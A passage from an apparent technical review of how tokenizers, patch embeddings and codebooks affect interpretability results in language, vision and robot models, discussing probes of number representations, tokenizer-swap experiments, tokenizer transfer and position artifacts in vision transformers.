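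Fu and colleagues also varied the numeral system, training models on 6-digit addition in three bases:

| Base | Remainders that became readable |
|---|---|
| 10 | Modulo 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | Modulo 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

The periods therefore come from the way numbers are written. Fu and colleagues explain the results with the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that knowing a number's remainder modulo 10 is equivalent to knowing its remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5. A model can solve these two smaller problems independently and combine the answers. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but base 16 does not split because its only prime factor is 2. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the parity of a sum depends only on the parity of the two numbers in any base, so a model working in base 16 could still have benefited from learning parity.

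### The tokenizer also sets the task

A tokenizer determines both what a language model reads and what it must produce in a single step. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the two by training small transformers on 3-digit addition with every combination of input and output format. They wrote numbers with the units digit first, so a model could compute each digit of the sum without looking ahead. The table shows average accuracy for the five best checkpoints in each condition, and which digits of the sum a linear probe could read just before the model began its answer.

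| Input | Output | Correct sums | Digits readable in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit by digit | Digit by digit | 100% | Units |
| Whole numbers | Digit by digit | 98.6% | Units |
| Digit by digit | Whole numbers | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | All three, units less clearly |

The probe results depend on the output format. A model that has to produce "578" in one step must work out all three digits by then, while a model that produces one digit at a time can work out the later digits in later steps. If a study compared Llama 3 with a digit-level model and found the full sum only in Llama 3's activations, the cause could be the unit each model predicts, even if both were equally good at arithmetic.

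Baeumel and colleagues also conclude that the output format drives performance. Their training curves support this, but the accuracies in their table support it less clearly, because both mixed conditions reach about 99% and only whole-number input with whole-number output does much worse. The input format also mattered when they wrote numbers in the usual order, where the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from later digits. Models with digit-by-digit output then computed some of the later digits in advance. A probe recovered the second digit 29% of the time when the input was also in digits, and 69% when it was in whole numbers.

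Production models use the same tokenizer for input and output, so researchers can't separate the two effects. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) makes a similar argument about Gemma 2, which reads and writes single digits, and Llama 3. Baeumel and colleagues report that this earlier study found a separate pathway for each of three digit positions in models with multi-digit tokens, but only one pathway in digit-level models. They also surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference.

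### How precisely embeddings identify a number

Fourier peaks and remainders describe part of what a number's embedding contains, whereas Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tried to recover the exact integer. An ordinary classifier is poorly suited to this because each integer has only one embedding, so a number left out of training is a class the classifier has never seen. Their probe uses a fixed table of sine and cosine values for every integer from 0 to 999. It learns to map the embeddings and these values into a shared space, then picks the integer whose values best match the embedding.

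The probe identified held-out numbers almost perfectly in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested. It scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers, so the sine waves built into the probe cannot produce the result by themselves. These controls don't show whether the precision requires a language model. Running the same probe on word vectors would help to answer that.

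OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the probe did badly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so accurate addition doesn't require embeddings of this form. In Llama 3 1B, the probe failed on only four numbers. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of those numbers to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests that Llama 3 1B uses the pattern, although the test is very small.

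Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared number embeddings between models and called them almost perfectly universal. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model, which was not true of random word pieces. But they chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, and they left out models above 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B. The models also split numbers into tokens in the same way and presumably train on similar text. We would expect them to agree if the text and the numeral system are responsible for much of the pattern.

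Numbers that span several tokens are a better test of what the layers add, because the embedding of one token contains nothing about the tokens before it. Štefánik and colleagues recovered the previous token from the activation at a number's last token with 99% accuracy in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates activations into predicted tokens, recovered previous number tokens at most half the time. The attention layers must have moved information about the earlier tokens to the last one, but only a comparison with an untrained network could show how much of the 99% accuracy depends on training.

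Fu and colleagues also probed multi-token numbers, up to 999,999, and reported nearly perfect scores for remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100. The tokenizer can account for most of this. If a model reads 123,456 as "123" and "456", the last token is enough to determine all four remainders. The remainder modulo 7 depends on both tokens, and scores for it were at chance, but it was not readable for single-token numbers in most of these models either. Modulo 3 would be a more useful test for Llama-3-8B, which scored 99.8 on it for single-token numbers.

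Numbers written as words provide clearer evidence of learning. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) trained probes on numerals in Llama 3 8B and then applied them to the words "zero" to "fifty". At layer 14, the probes identified 68.6% of the numbers. The tokens of "twenty-two" share no digits with "22", so neither the tokenizer nor the shape of the numeral can explain this result. The model has learned to represent the two forms similarly.

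Developers can also build periodicity into the input encoder. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, examine a method called FoNE, which represents each number by sines and cosines of different frequencies. If one writes each sine and cosine pair as a complex number, the code F satisfies

F(x + y) = F(x) ⊙ F(y),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding angles, with no need to carry digits, although multiplication has no comparably simple rule. This may be why periodic codes are useful to models that learn them from data. In a model with FoNE, though, finding a periodic number code at the input would only confirm how the encoder works.

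### Months, years and states

Other ordered concepts show similar patterns. Karkada and colleagues, whose theory derives maps and timelines from word co-occurrence, also tested how much the circle formed by the months depends on months appearing together. They removed the co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics and recomputed the word vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "hurricane" are also tied to seasons and connect the months indirectly. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

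A circle of months in a language model could therefore come entirely from the corpus. The layers do help with "May", which static vectors place badly because the word has other meanings. In Gemma 2 2B, context makes the meaning clear, and the months form a better circle as they pass through the layers.

Two patterns in the same experiments come from the tokenizer. Gemma 2 2B reads years digit by digit, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar because the last digits match. For American states, the direction of greatest variance in the activations mainly separated out two-token names, such as "New York" and "West Virginia". Karkada and colleagues left that direction out of their maps. Someone who didn't check the tokens might have looked for a geographic or historical explanation.

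Llama-3.1-8B also does not use the circle of months to calculate with months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as "what is six months after August?" and found that it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Copying the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and copying in the other direction made it answer "14". Even when the model gave the wrong month, this method recovered the correct sum 63% of the time.

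The addition happens in layer 18, where 28 neurons compute waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. These neurons make up about 0.2% of the layer's feed-forward block. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these waves on ordinary sums, then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to amplify the waves tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the activation also carry the sum. In layer 18, they found no circle of months at the position where the model computes its answer.

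## Changing a language model's tokenizer

The most direct way to find out what a tokenizer contributes is to change it and retrain the model, as some of the experiments on addition and DNA did. Retraining is expensive for models of ordinary text, and released models differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the tokenizer's effect. Altıntaş and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when questions contain typos, unusual characters and similar changes. Llama-3.1-8B lost 19% of its accuracy and Qwen3-8B lost 11%, but when they trained two otherwise identical models with the Llama and Qwen tokenizers, both lost 26%. The gap between the released models therefore probably comes from their training data, the length of their training or some other difference, rather than their tokenizers.

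### Fourteen tokenizers and one training recipe

Those two models belong to TokSuite, a set of 14 language models that each use a different published tokenizer. All have the same architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the embedding tables, and were trained on the same English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi documents in the same order. Altıntaş and colleagues merged the 14 vocabularies into one list, drew a random vector for each entry, and initialized each model's embeddings with the vectors for its own tokens. If two vocabularies both contain "dog", its vector therefore starts out the same in both models.

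The accompanying test has about 5,000 examples, based on easy questions such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers altered the questions in realistic ways, for instance by typing Turkish on an English keyboard, which turns "ş" into "s". The relative drop is (a − a′)/a, where a is a model's accuracy on the original questions and a′ is its accuracy on the altered ones. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

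| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Training text seen | Accuracy, original questions | Average drop | Drop for styled characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 GB | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 259 | 100 GB | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 GB | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 GB | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 GB | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
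| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 411 GB | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 GB | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

XGLM's result for styled characters is the clearest case of an effect that comes from the encoder rather than the learned model. Its tokenizer converts decorative Unicode letters to ordinary ones before it looks up any tokens, so the model never receives the altered text. Without this category, the XGLM and Llama tokenizers have the same average drop, 0.23. The drawback of the conversion is that a model with this tokenizer can't write such characters or tell them from ordinary letters.

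TokenMonster has the smallest average drop even though its vocabulary comes from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it splits a given word in fewer ways, for example by using one token for "hello" with or without a space before it. But its model also has the lowest accuracy on the original questions, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that it answers more of the altered questions correctly. Multiplying the averages gives a rough accuracy on the altered questions of 0.63 for TokenMonster and 0.65 for Qwen 3.

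Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Three models with the Llama tokenizer and different random starting weights had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, a spread that covers much of the range between tokenizers. The models with different tokenizers also trained on different amounts of text, because each trained on the same number of tokens and some tokenizers fit more text into a token. When Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on identical text, the drops were between 0.23 and 0.25, and Comma's advantage over Llama disappeared.

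They conclude that the tokenizer is the main influence on robustness, ahead of model size and training. Their figures for Qwen count against this. With the same tokenizer, the drop is 0.26 for the model in the suite but 0.11 for the released 8-billion-parameter model. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst tokenizers in the suite.

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that tokenizers matter. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of text, because loss per token would be misleading when a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others. In all 31 languages tested, bits per byte varied more between tokenizers than between random seeds, although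 they estimated the variation between seeds from only five tokenizers. Sixteen of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one language.

Meister and colleagues also predicted much of this without a language model. They used nine statistics of how each tokenizer splits text to predict which of two tokenizers would give the lower average bits per byte, and were right 89% of the time. Such statistics are a useful encoder-only baseline for comparing tokenizers.

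### A benchmark collapse in French

In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter model on French text for BabyLM, a competition for language models trained on at most 100 million words. They tried to improve on it with a second model that had a smaller tokenizer and whose training data included Wikipedia articles chosen for a test of world knowledge and instructions in the format of another benchmark. The second model scored 43.3% on a set of translated language-understanding tasks, down from 51.0% for the first.

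The new training data was an obvious possible cause. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the second model answered "non" 97.6% of the time, although the correct answer was "oui" for 62.2% of them. The instructions in the new data could have taught it to prefer "non". To find the cause, Wasserman and Beauchemin rebuilt the first model and then made one change at a time.

| Model | Tokenizer | Language-understanding tasks | Grammar test |
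|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50,000 tokens | 51.0% | 83.5% |
| New data and new tokenizer | 16,000 tokens | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| Rebuild of the original | 50,000 tokens | 46.1% | 83.1% |
| Rebuild with the instructions | 50,000 tokens | 50.7% | 83.3% |
| Rebuild with the chosen Wikipedia articles | 50,000 tokens | 50.7% | 83.1% |
| Rebuild with the new tokenizer | 16,000 tokens | 43.5% | 82.7% |

Only the tokenizer swap brought the score down to the level of the second model. Wasserman and Beauchemin conclude that the tokenizer caused the collapse and that the score reflects the vocabulary rather than any ability at the tasks. This is plausible because the scoring method compares the probabilities of single answer tokens such as "oui" and "non", so a small shift in favour of one token can change hundreds of answers. The score on the grammar test, which compares whole sentences, hardly changed.

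The rebuild weakens this conclusion. It used the same text and tokenizer as the original model, but a different random seed changed the sentence order, and this alone lowered the score by 4.9 points. Compared with the rebuild, the tokenizer swap lowered the score by only 2.6 points. The apparent gains of 4.6 points from the instructions and the Wikipedia articles could also come from reshuffling. With one run per condition, the experiment can't separate the effects of the tokenizer and sentence order. Training each version on several shuffles would make that possible. The tokenizers also differ in training data as well as size. The smaller one learned its vocabulary from a part of the corpus that includes speech to children, while the larger one used the whole corpus.

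### Fitting a new vocabulary to a trained model

Tokenizer transfer changes the vocabulary of a trained model without retraining its layers. Developers use it when a model splits text in some language into too many tokens, which slows the model down. The difficulty is finding input vectors for the new tokens that the existing layers can use.

Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, find them by imitating the original model's attention. They cut a text into the shortest segments that both tokenizers respect, so that no token crosses a boundary. In an attention layer, the output at a token is a weighted sum of vectors from that token and the ones before it. At the last token of segment i, segment j contributes

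s_ij = Σ_t A_it v_t,

where t runs over the tokens in segment j, A_it is the attention weight on token t, and v_t is that token's vector in the attention layer. The full output is the sum of these contributions. Suppose the old tokenizer splits "methane" into two tokens with weights 0.2 and 0.1, and the new one has a single token for it. The old contribution is 0.2v₁ + 0.1v₂, and training adjusts the new token's input vector until its own weighted vector comes close to that. The training loss is the average squared difference between the old and new contributions at one chosen layer. Every layer stays frozen, and so do the vectors of tokens that both vocabularies contain.

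They added more than 80,000 tokens to Gemma 3 12B's tokenizer to improve its coverage of Ukrainian, and matched attention at the twelfth layer. The table gives averages on Ukrainian tests.

| Method | Multiple-choice tests (accuracy) | Translation and summarization (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and tokenizer | 78.18 | 12.68 |
| New vectors averaged from similar old tokens | 42.96 | 2.07 |
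| Same, then trained on next-token prediction | 73.78 | 8.72 |
| Same, then trained to match attention | 77.27 | 11.81 |

The layers above the twelfth were not used in the fitting, yet they worked almost as well with the new tokens as with the old ones. Their computations therefore depend much more on the vectors they receive from the layers below than on how Ukrainian words are split into tokens. Consistent with this, Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl found that performance rose as they moved the matching layer up through the early layers, then levelled off. They connect this with earlier evidence that models assemble words from fragments in those layers.

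Despite this success, the vocabulary can still affect what a model learns. The old vocabulary is still there, and the new vectors were trained to suit layers that had developed with it. Those layers might have turned out differently if the developers had used the new tokenizer from the start. Recovery was also less complete in smaller models. Across four other languages, Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 58.3 to 55.2 on multiple-choice tests and from 10.8 to 6.1 on translation and summarization.

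Test scores also don't show whether the transferred model reaches its answers in the same way as the original. Since the layers are identical, one could apply an SAE trained on the original model to the transferred one and check whether the same features respond to the same words.

### Whole words from single characters

A model's tokenizer normally splits a given text in one way, but researchers can bypass it and supply other tokens that spell the same text. This changes the input without changing the model's weights. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models trained on ordinary tokens multiple-choice questions split into single-character tokens.

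They looked for whole words inside the models by comparing the activation at each character with every row of the input embedding table and noting the five best matches. A layer's recovery score is the share of the text's ordinary tokens that appear among these matches at any position. The table shows the highest score of any layer on a set of easy science questions.

| Model | Accuracy with ordinary tokens | Change with single characters | Recovery score |
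|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

At layer 0, these inputs contain only vectors for letters, so the layers must have assembled the words. Single-letter words can't account for much of the score, because tokens of two, three and four characters had recovery scores of 63% or more in all three models. The tokenizer still influences the result indirectly, since the recovered units are entries in the vocabulary the model trained with.

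The recovery score doesn't predict which model loses the least accuracy on character-level input, since Qwen loses the least despite having the lowest score. Yang and colleagues found a closer connection within model families, where models that recover more words in their early layers also lose less accuracy.

They tested whether the models use the recovered words by deleting them. For a token with output vector w, they replaced the activation h at each of its characters with

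h − (h · w)w,

which removes the part of h that points along w if w has length 1. They did this from a chosen layer to the end of the network. Starting in the early layers lowered accuracy sharply, while starting late made little difference. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, but deleting those did most of the damage.

This is good evidence that the early word representations matter, though starting the deletions earlier also means deleting at more layers. The main experiments don't include deletions along the vectors of unrelated tokens, which would show how much damage comes simply from disturbing the activations.

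A second intervention, in which Yang and colleagues blocked attention between characters of the same word, also supports the result. Blocking it from an early layer onwards reduced accuracy much more than blocking it only in later layers, and blocking it in just the first five layers also reduced the recovery scores. The models evidently use early attention to join letters into words.

### Two token sequences for one word

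Models can also produce unusual splits themselves. Gemma 3's vocabulary has a token for "unbelievable", but the model can write the word as "un", "bel" and "ievable". In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) put brackets around some words in news articles and asked models to replace those words and change nothing else. Across more than 11,000 trials, a noticeable share of the outputs contained the original word split into different tokens.

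Ayoobi and colleagues call these cases phantom edits and argue that the models incorrectly treat a new token sequence as a new word. They sort the edits into eight types, including changes to the space before a word, splits such as "HIV" into "H" and "IV", and a separated plural "s". In Gemma 3 4B, however, 72% of the cases replaced a single token with another single token. They attribute most of these to pairs of tokens that differ only in a leading space.

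The brackets might cause some of these failures. A word straight after an opening bracket usually gets the token without a leading space, while the same word after a space gets the token with one. If only one version of the text has the brackets, copying the word changes its token. A model that copied the word this way would have failed to follow the instruction, but not because it treated the two spellings as different words. Naming the target words in the instruction instead of bracketing them would test this.

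Ayoobi and colleagues also prevented the models from generating the tokens that spell the original word. Phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5% of outputs, and most models left fewer words unchanged. The researchers take this as proof that the models could do the task all along. But the ban makes copying harder whatever the reason for it, so it should lead to more replacements in any case.

This study examined only the models' output, so it can't show whether the two spellings have different representations inside the model. The word-recovery results suggest that the early layers often give different spellings of a word similar representations. A model could do that for words in its input and still produce unusual spellings in its output.

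### Comparing activations across tokenizers

TokSuite, the 54-tokenizer experiment and the French swap all measure behaviour. Similar scores don't imply similar internal structure, or vice versa, so these results can't establish whether a probe result, an SAE feature or a circuit would persist after a change of tokenizer. Few studies have compared these directly in models that differ only in their tokenizer, and such comparisons are especially hard to find for SAE features and circuits.

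The clearest internal comparisons are the addition experiments by Fu and colleagues and Baeumel and colleagues, in which splitting numbers differently changed what a probe could decode. For ordinary language, Altıntaş and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of mT5 and ByT5, which share their architecture and data. ByT5, which takes bytes as input, needed more layers to encode information about word forms, as one would expect if it first has to assemble the words.

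Other work compares existing models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found similar probe results for word identity and grammatical form in models with different tokenizers. This suggests that the pattern is robust, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes one dictionary of features for several language models. Such a dictionary could help isolate that effect if the models differed only in their tokenizers.

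SAE features are a good candidate for this kind of test because many depend on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that ranked highest as signs of reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens. A new tokenizer might split or merge those tokens, which could change the features even if the model reasoned in the same way. Altıntaş et al. and Meister et al. have released their models, so other researchers could train SAEs on them.

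Even a carefully matched swap changes several things at once.

| What changes with the tokenizer | Example | Effect on a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | A Farsi word takes 7.72 tokens on average with ByT5 and 1.36 with XGLM | More tokens mean more computation per word and less text in a context of fixed length |
| Vocabulary size | XGLM's embedding table has almost 1,000 times as many rows as ByT5's | The model has more parameters, and each token has fewer training examples |
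| Training text seen | For the same text, the Comma model needs 170 billion tokens and the Llama model 105 billion | Matching the text makes the number of training steps unequal, and the reverse |
| Prediction target | One model predicts a whole word, another its first piece | The activations at that point have to prepare different answers |
| Reading position | One model has a single vector for a word, another has several | The researcher must choose which vectors to compare |

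The reading position is the easiest of these to overlook, because any script that extracts activations has to make some choice. Taking the last token is common, and *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) does so to measure the distance between a model's representations of different splits of the same word. Only at the last token has the model processed the whole word. Averaging the pieces can lose information. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, whole-word vectors solved analogies such as "king − man + woman" much better than averages of the pieces' vectors did, in every model tested.

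A reasonable way to compare models with different tokenizers is to compare their activations at the ends of the segments that Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl used for transfer. Both models have processed the same text by the end of each segment, so a difference between their activations there can't be due to one having processed more of a word than the other.

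## Image patches and learned codebooks

A text tokenizer can use spaces and common words, but an image has no obvious units. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut it into equal squares regardless of what it shows. Shifting the image one pixel sideways changes the contents of every square, much as deleting one base changes every non-overlapping k-mer after it. A patch embedding can preserve all the information in a square, while a codebook nearly always discards some of it.

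### What a patch embedding keeps

In ViT-B, a common size of model, each 16 × 16 patch contains 768 colour values, and the patch embedding turns them into a vector of 768 numbers:

v = Wp + b,

where p is the list of colour values, W is a 768 × 768 matrix and b is a constant vector. If W is invertible, as a random matrix almost always is, one can recover the patch exactly as p = W⁻¹(v − b). A linear probe on v is also a linear function of p, so it can do no more than a linear classifier on the patch's raw pixels. That classifier is therefore the encoder-only baseline for a patch embedding. Smaller models lose information at this step. ViT-S has vectors of 384 numbers, so with the same patches W must discard at least half of the directions in which patches can vary.

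Since a random W preserves the patch, training it may be unnecessary. Chen, Xie and He (2021) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* with MoCo v3, a method that trains a ViT without labels by matching two crops of the same image. They found that sudden jumps in the gradients began in the patch embedding, so they froze it at its random starting values. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset, rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points, depending on the learning rate. Freezing also helped with three other training methods.

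Chen, Xie and He attribute the gain to more stable training, not to any advantage of random filters. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) found that a learned patch embedding worked better in the much smaller ViT-Tiny, where instability was not the main problem. Compression may also matter there, because ViT-Tiny normally has only 192 numbers per vector. A random map keeps an arbitrary quarter of the directions, when training could select the most useful ones. The later layers of larger models can evidently learn what they need from untrained inputs, as with Bochkov's frozen drawings of characters.

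### Position patterns in image features

Attention doesn't use the order of its inputs, so a ViT also needs a position encoding. Many ViTs add a learned vector for each grid position to the patch's vector. Others use rotary encoding, which rotates attention's query and key vectors by angles that depend on each patch's row and column. Both methods can leave patterns in the output that don't depend on the image.

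In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict each patch's horizontal and vertical position from the output of frozen models. They used white noise and microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom. In white noise no patch differs systematically from any other, so a probe can succeed only by using information the network added. The table shows the probes' R².

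| Model | Training | Position encoding | Microscope images | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (small) | Without labels | Learned vectors | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3 (small) | Without labels | Rotary | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Masked autoencoder | Without labels | Learned vectors | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SAM | Without labels, then on segmentation | Learned vectors | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| ViT classifier | On ImageNet labels | Learned vectors | 0.07 | −0.05 |
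| CLIP | On captions | Learned vectors | 0.12 | −0.06 |

The information about position comes from the position encoding, but training determines how easily a probe can recover it from the output. A probe could score near zero even if the network retained this information, since each probe trained on only about 2.5% of an image's patches.

These patterns can mislead an analysis that uses no labels. When Pawlowsky and colleagues clustered DINOv2's features for a microscope image of an alloy, the clusters divided the image partly by position instead of material. Setting the four most position-dependent entries of each vector to zero lowered R² on microscope images only from 0.86 to 0.84. They had more success when they retrained DINOv2 to imitate its original features using an encoding that depends only on the distance between patches. Probes could then no longer predict position in white noise,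 while scores on standard segmentation tests stayed about the same.

A noise image can also help remove the pattern without retraining. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, noticed that DINOv3 tends to match patches from the left side of one photograph with patches from the left side of another, whatever they show. They passed a noise image through the frozen model and found the main directions of its patch vectors. If the columns of B are these directions and each row of F is a patch vector from a real image, the corrected vectors are

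F̃ = F(I − BBᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. This improved the matching of corresponding points between images by up to 6.6 percentage points. *DINO-KNN* (2026) uses the same correction. It may also remove some content, because position and content go together in real photographs, where the sky is usually at the top. Cuttano and colleagues keep the original vectors for grouping patches within a single image, where position is useful.

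The type of position encoding can determine which SAE features a researcher finds. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, trained SAEs on an early layer of four ViTs with learned position vectors. In each, about 20 of 3,840 features responded mainly to particular rows or columns, and together they covered the grid like a coordinate system. In one model, a probe identified a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time. Switching off these features lowered that to 22.9%, while switching off the same number of random features lowered it only to 99.1%.

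In four ViTs with rotary encoding, Mannes and colleagues found no comparable features, although probes could still recover rows and columns, especially near the edge of the image. This is probably because learned vectors put position directly into the activations, whereas rotary encoding affects only the attention weights, at every layer. Comparing only the SAE features could therefore wrongly suggest that only the models with learned vectors had learned a coordinate system. SAEs were also less reliable on the rotary models, so failing to find such features there is weaker evidence that they are absent.

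The coordinate features affect the output. Moving them between patches of the same image lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than replacing them with those from the same position in another image. Neighbouring patches in a photograph look alike, which by itself makes their activations similar. To measure the effect of position separately from that of content, Mannes and colleagues also shuffled the patches while leaving the position signals in place.

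Position encodings don't explain every irregularity in a ViT's features. *ElasticDino* (2026) describes them as a significant contributor in plain regions, where only position varies from patch to patch, but also notes that dividing an image into patches makes objects spread beyond their true edges. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) finds that position vectors alone can't account for the irregularities, and *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the training objective. The patch embedding can matter too. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), a probe correctly identified every patch's position in PVTv2, which has overlapping patches and convolutions.

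### A codebook with four entries

A codebook changes the input much more than a patch embedding does. Consider a 2 × 2 patch of grey pixels with brightness from 0 to 10, and an encoder that averages each column. A patch with rows (0, 9) and (2, 7) becomes z = (1, 8). Suppose the codebook contains

- v₁ = (0, 0), a dark patch
- v₂ = (10, 10), a bright patch
- v₃ = (0, 10), an edge from dark to bright
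- v₄ = (10, 0), an edge from bright to dark

The tokenizer computes the squared distance ‖z − v_k‖² to each entry and passes on the number of the nearest one.

| z | Distance to v₁ | Distance to v₂ | Distance to v₃ | Distance to v₄ | Index passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) | 65 | 85 | 5 | 145 | 3 |
| (4, 6) | 52 | 52 | 32 | 72 | 3 |
| (4.9, 4.9) | 48.02 | 52.02 | 50.02 | 50.02 | 1 |
| (5.1, 5.1) | 52.02 | 48.02 | 50.02 | 50.02 | 2 |

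Swapping the two rows of the original patch leaves z unchanged, so the encoder has already lost the vertical detail. Quantization then gives the faint edge (4, 6) the same index as the sharp edge (1, 8), so no downstream model can tell them apart.

Quantization can also exaggerate a difference. The last two patches are almost the same grey, yet one gets the index for dark and the other the index for bright. As with token IDs, the model has to learn from the data which indices have similar entries.

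Residual quantization, which is common in audio, keeps more detail by using a second codebook to quantize the difference between the input and the first entry. Subtracting v₃ leaves (1, −2) for the sharp edge and (4, −4) for the faint one, so a suitable second codebook could separate them.

### How arbitrary the codes are

Training usually rewards a codebook for accurate reconstruction, which very different codebooks can achieve. The tokenizer of a robot system called Moto describes the change between two video frames with eight tokens from a codebook of 128 entries. In *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions*, Jadhav (2026) trained this tokenizer twice, from different random seeds, and encoded the same 1,280 clips with both versions.

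Index 5 in one version might mean the same as index 90 in the other, so Jadhav matched the indices to maximize agreement. The versions still agreed on only 4.1% of 10,240 tokens. Randomly pairing the tokens gave 3.9%, because the matching also picks up chance agreement. Both versions nevertheless reconstructed the frames well.

One version had trained for 150,000 steps and the other for 99,000, with a change of GPU partway through, so the seed was not the only difference. The comparison also pairs tokens by their position in the sequence of eight. If one version encodes the gripper in its first token and the other in its fifth, agreement would be low even if the full sequences contained the same information. Jadhav acknowledges that the result doesn't rule this out. Predicting each token of one version from all eight tokens of the other could test this.

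The codes were also sensitive to rounding. When Jadhav ran the released Moto tokenizer in 16-bit precision (bf16) instead of 32-bit, 74% of the tokens changed. Only 2% changed in a tokenizer with random weights, so training must have placed many inputs close to a boundary between entries, like the two grey patches above. These changes may affect the robot. With codes from the 16-bit tokenizer, a trained policy's predicted arm movements shifted by 60% of their size, although the lower precision also altered another part of the system.

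Audio tokens can change even when the tokenizer and the precision stay the same. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, encoded short pieces of speech once by themselves and once within the full recording. Only 40% of the tokens matched with EnCodec, a widely used audio tokenizer that had eight codebooks in this test, and 7% matched with FunCodec. Agreement was higher in the first few codebooks, where EnCodec reached 61%. The encoders use the surrounding sound to compute each token, so the same sound doesn't always get the same token.

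Some codebook entries have no meaning to find because the tokenizer never uses them. *StableVQ* (2026) describes codebook collapse, a failure in which most of the codebook goes unused.

This limits what we can learn from labeling an individual code. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, look for the codes that represent concepts such as "dog" in image generators. They train a classifier to recognize the concept from an image's codebook vectors, then use its gradients to find the most important codes. The classifier picked the correct category out of 1,000 for 53% of generated images. Its input doesn't include the generator's activations, so its list of dog codes describes the codebook, not how the generator represents dogs.

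How often the generator produces those codes is a separate question from which codes the codebook contains. Given the neutral prompt "doctor", one generator produced images that averaged 8.55 tokens associated with white doctors and 2.32 associated with Black doctors. This gap is evidence of bias in the generator, and the same bias could appear with entirely different codes if the codebook were retrained. Image codebooks may not be as unstable as Moto's, but retraining the codebook with a second seed and repeating the analysis would show which findings depend on a particular codebook.

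### Permuting the codebook

Codes can be arbitrary between training runs and still have a meaningful arrangement within one codebook. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, tested this with robot policies that predict action tokens from camera images. A standard policy treats the tokens as unrelated labels. Their alternative converts the policy's output into a vector u and gives each token k the score

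−τ‖u − v_k‖²,

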